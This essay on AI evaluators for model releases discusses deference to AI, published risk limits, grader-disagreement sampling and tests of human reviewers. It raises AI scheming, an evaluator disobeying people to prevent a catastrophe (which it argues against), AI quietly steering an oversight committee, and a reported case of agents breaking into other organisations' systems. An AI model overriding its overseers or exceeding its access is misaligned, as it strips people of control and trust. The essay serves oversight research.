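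Payment reduces the problem, because the AI could spend its earnings on softening a catastrophe. If it expects to be able to do so with probability q, only a share 1 − q of catastrophes would go unsoftened, and it will obey instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about

1 / (1 − q)

That is a factor of 2 when q is 50% and 10 when q is 90%. But an instruction that raised the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand would require q to be at least 99.9%. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies to make sure that any concern an AI has for welfare is limited by respect for rules, laws and instructions. The same advice applies to an AI evaluator. Its concern for everyone at risk should guide what it investigates and reports, but should not permit it to act alone.

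### How much people could hand over

The most ambitious plans would give AI systems far more to do than evaluation. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny described one such plan, deference, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. AI systems would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside threats and make strategic decisions, without people checking each result. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that other work has already ruled out scheming. Even then, they consider rushed deference hugely risky and would much prefer more time. But they think it is probably the best strategy available if developers can't get more time.

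They aim for an AI whose abilities, wisdom and judgment are competitive with those of the top human experts in safety research. They would not wait for a much more capable one, because it would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. An AI at the expert level might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. Its judgment could be imperfect as long as it was good enough to make its successors wiser and better aligned. They guess that, with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, such AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, but they put a question mark after that figure, and no experiment supports it.

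Top experts disagree strongly about AI risk, so the goal of matching expert judgment leaves open which expert an AI evaluator should match. Greenblatt and Stastny expect evidence to resolve many of the disagreements, and note that AI systems could pursue several approaches at once. That should help with factual disputes, such as whether a training method prevents deception, but not when two experts agree that a risk is 3% and disagree about whether to take it.

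Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. AI systems would make many of the short-run decisions, including when to advance capabilities, but would remain open to correction by a group of people or a human-run institution. Because rivals would also be advancing, building a more capable system before anyone was confident of its alignment might sometimes reduce the overall risk.

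Such choices can depend on values as much as the long-run ones do. Suppose that advancing now carries a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that a rival state takes permanent control of the world. Waiting changes these to 1% and 6%. If permanent control by the rival is d times as bad as extinction, advancing is better when

4 + d < 1 + 6d

which means that d must be above 0.6. Someone who considers tyranny nearly as bad as extinction would advance, and someone who thinks people can live through it and hope would wait. An AI system that made this choice would be using some value of d, whether or not anyone had discussed it. The choice could also settle who governs the Earth, which people were supposed to decide later.

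If both dangers were extinction, the total risk would be about 5% for advancing and 7% for waiting, and the choice would depend only on the estimates. People could delegate such decisions by stating the range of values they take seriously and letting AI systems act when the same option is best across that range. If the range for d ran from 0.7 to 1, the AI systems could advance without asking, but if it ran from 0.3 to 0.9, they would have to ask. People would need to set the range early, because a month of human deliberation would equal two and a half years of working time for an AI working 30 times as fast, which would create strong pressure to skip the question.

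Greenblatt and Stastny allow for partial deference, in which people keep making the strategic decisions until AI systems are good enough to make them. They expect human work to become uncompetitive soon afterwards.

They also say that developers should defer only when their best guess is that deferring beats the alternatives. They call this the indifference point, and warn that deferring there might eventually be extremely risky as time runs out. If refusing to defer meant a 40% chance of catastrophe from a rival's AI, deferring with a 30% chance of catastrophe would be the better choice, but hardly anyone would have agreed to that risk. An AI evaluator that reported only that deference was "better than the alternatives" would be hiding the 30% risk.

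Candour is one reason to publish the figure. Another is that people who learn of it may change the alternatives. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that the indifference point depends on how likely developers are to persuade others to act differently. If publishing the 30% figure led governments to restrain the rival, and this cut the risk of refusing from 40% to 10%, deferring would no longer be the better choice.

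*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI scenarios, explains why trustworthiness alone is not enough. It distinguishes handing over trust, which means giving AI systems enough power to betray people successfully, from handing over decisions. A nonprofit's board might reject a perfectly honest and obedient candidate for chief executive because she would take bigger risks than the board wants. Likewise, an honest AI evaluator that people could always overrule might be a poor choice to set their risk tolerance.

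In a comment on the draft, Greenblatt argues that getting an AI to be wise and make a real effort on tasks nobody can check may be harder than getting one that doesn't seek power. If he is right, good intentions would be easier to achieve than the other qualities an AI evaluator needs before people could leave decisions to it.

### Dividing the work

Before any test, the people with authority over a release should therefore publish the highest probability they will accept for each harm, along with rules for classifying doubtful results and for changing these limits.

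The AI evaluator then runs the tests and reports its estimate, as Jeffrey would have wanted. It also shows what the estimate implies at several levels of risk tolerance. In the example, suppose reasonable changes to the evaluator's assumptions could move the 3% estimate anywhere from 1% to 6%.

| Highest acceptable risk | Who chose it | Verdict at 3% | If the estimate were between 1% and 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
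| 0.1% | Citizens' panel | Withhold | No change |
| 2% | Outside advisers | Withhold | Release if below 2% |
| 5% | Developer (binding) | Release | Withhold if above 5% |
| 10% | Investors | Release | No change |

With this table in the report, the developer can claim only that the model met the developer's own limit, not that an AI found it safe. Readers will also see that a citizens' panel would have refused. The last column shows that a slightly higher estimate would reverse the binding verdict, so further testing could matter there, but no plausible result would satisfy the panel. Seeing the other rows could tempt a developer to switch to a more convenient one, so the binding limit has to be public from the start.

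People cannot read everything, so they need a rule for choosing what to read. Clegg and colleagues propose weighting several measures of an answer's quality, judging an error's severity by its context, and sending critical judgments to a person when automated evaluators disagree. They illustrate this with a simple system for assessing patients before surgery, which they have not tested as a finished product. They involve people because models have repeatedly proved unreliable judges on tasks that need specialist knowledge.

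The graver the possible harm, the fewer votes AI graders should need to call in a person. If five graders read a transcript that might show help with a biological weapon, one vote for "dangerous" could be enough, while a rude reply might need three votes.

People who review only the cases where graders disagree will miss the mistakes that graders share. Suppose two graders read 10,000 transcripts, both call 140 severe, disagree about 60, and both pass the other 9,800. People should read the 60 and also a random sample of the 9,800. If 1 in 200 of the passed transcripts is dangerous, a sample of 500 has a 92% chance of containing at least one dangerous transcript. If the rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance is only 22%, so a clean sample cannot rule out rare failures that both graders miss.

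An evaluator can also be given more power to stop a release than to allow one. It could be allowed to pause a release for three days, after which the pause would end unless a person renewed it. Only a person could approve the release. A mistaken pause would then delay the release by at most three days, and an evaluator that was too tolerant of risk could not launch anything by itself.

### If people do the job badly

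The division above requires people to understand only the outcomes and the alternatives, which an evaluator can explain in ordinary language. They do not have to understand the evidence well enough to check whether a risk is 3% or 13%. Board members and most members of a citizens' panel could not do that, and in future perhaps no human expert could.

But the limit is only as useful as the estimate, and automated research may contain errors that nobody detects. The evaluator's 3% estimate should therefore include the chance that its whole assessment is wrong, as in the earlier example of ten papers that shared one assumption. Outsiders should estimate that chance from the evaluator's record on problems with known answers, because the evaluator can't judge its own reliability well. However the work is divided, that record may be a poor guide to problems without known answers.

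People may also defer without admitting it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* imagines an oversight committee that formally controls a superintelligent AI. Whenever the members object, the AI patiently explains why they are wrong, and eventually they stop objecting. The draft compares them to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king has the formal authority, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would need to study the vizier. A commenter adds that a president who makes every decision himself, but always from an AI's briefings, may have handed over more control than he realises.

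Developers could measure this by mixing 20 deliberately flawed recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers approve 18, their sign-off adds little protection, and the developer should say openly that the AI is making the decision. Choosing and publishing the risk tolerance before seeing the evaluator's recommendation also helps, because the recommendation then can't influence it. A second evaluator that argues the opposite case might also help, as long as the reviewers can follow the argument.

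The hardest objection is that people may understand the evidence and still set a reckless limit because a rival is close behind. The AI Futures Project expects most leaders of AI programmes to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits. Greenblatt replies that handing over trust may be a good idea even when there is a serious chance that the AI systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Another commenter warns against treating such a handover as reasonable merely because it will probably happen. Competing developers can use Greenblatt's argument as an excuse, because each can point to the others as the worse alternative.

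A limit that a public authority enforced on every developer would remove much of that pressure. Companies do respond to demands for outside scrutiny, sometimes only in part. ITPro reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the company linked its embedded assessments to its commitments under a White House accord. thezvi welcomed the assessments but thought they fell short of what Altman had promised. Legal requirements can also lead companies to do only the minimum, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio.

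Until such a limit exists, a developer may hear an AI evaluator's objection and release the model anyway. If the evaluator was right, leaving the decision to people will have allowed a catastrophe that it might have prevented by disobeying. But to do better by disobeying, the evaluator would have to be right about the risk, how much risk is acceptable, and what its disobedience would lead to. People also couldn't tell whether a system that overrode them was acting for their own good or scheming. And an evaluator willing to override a 5% limit it considered too lax might also override a 0.1% limit it considered too strict.
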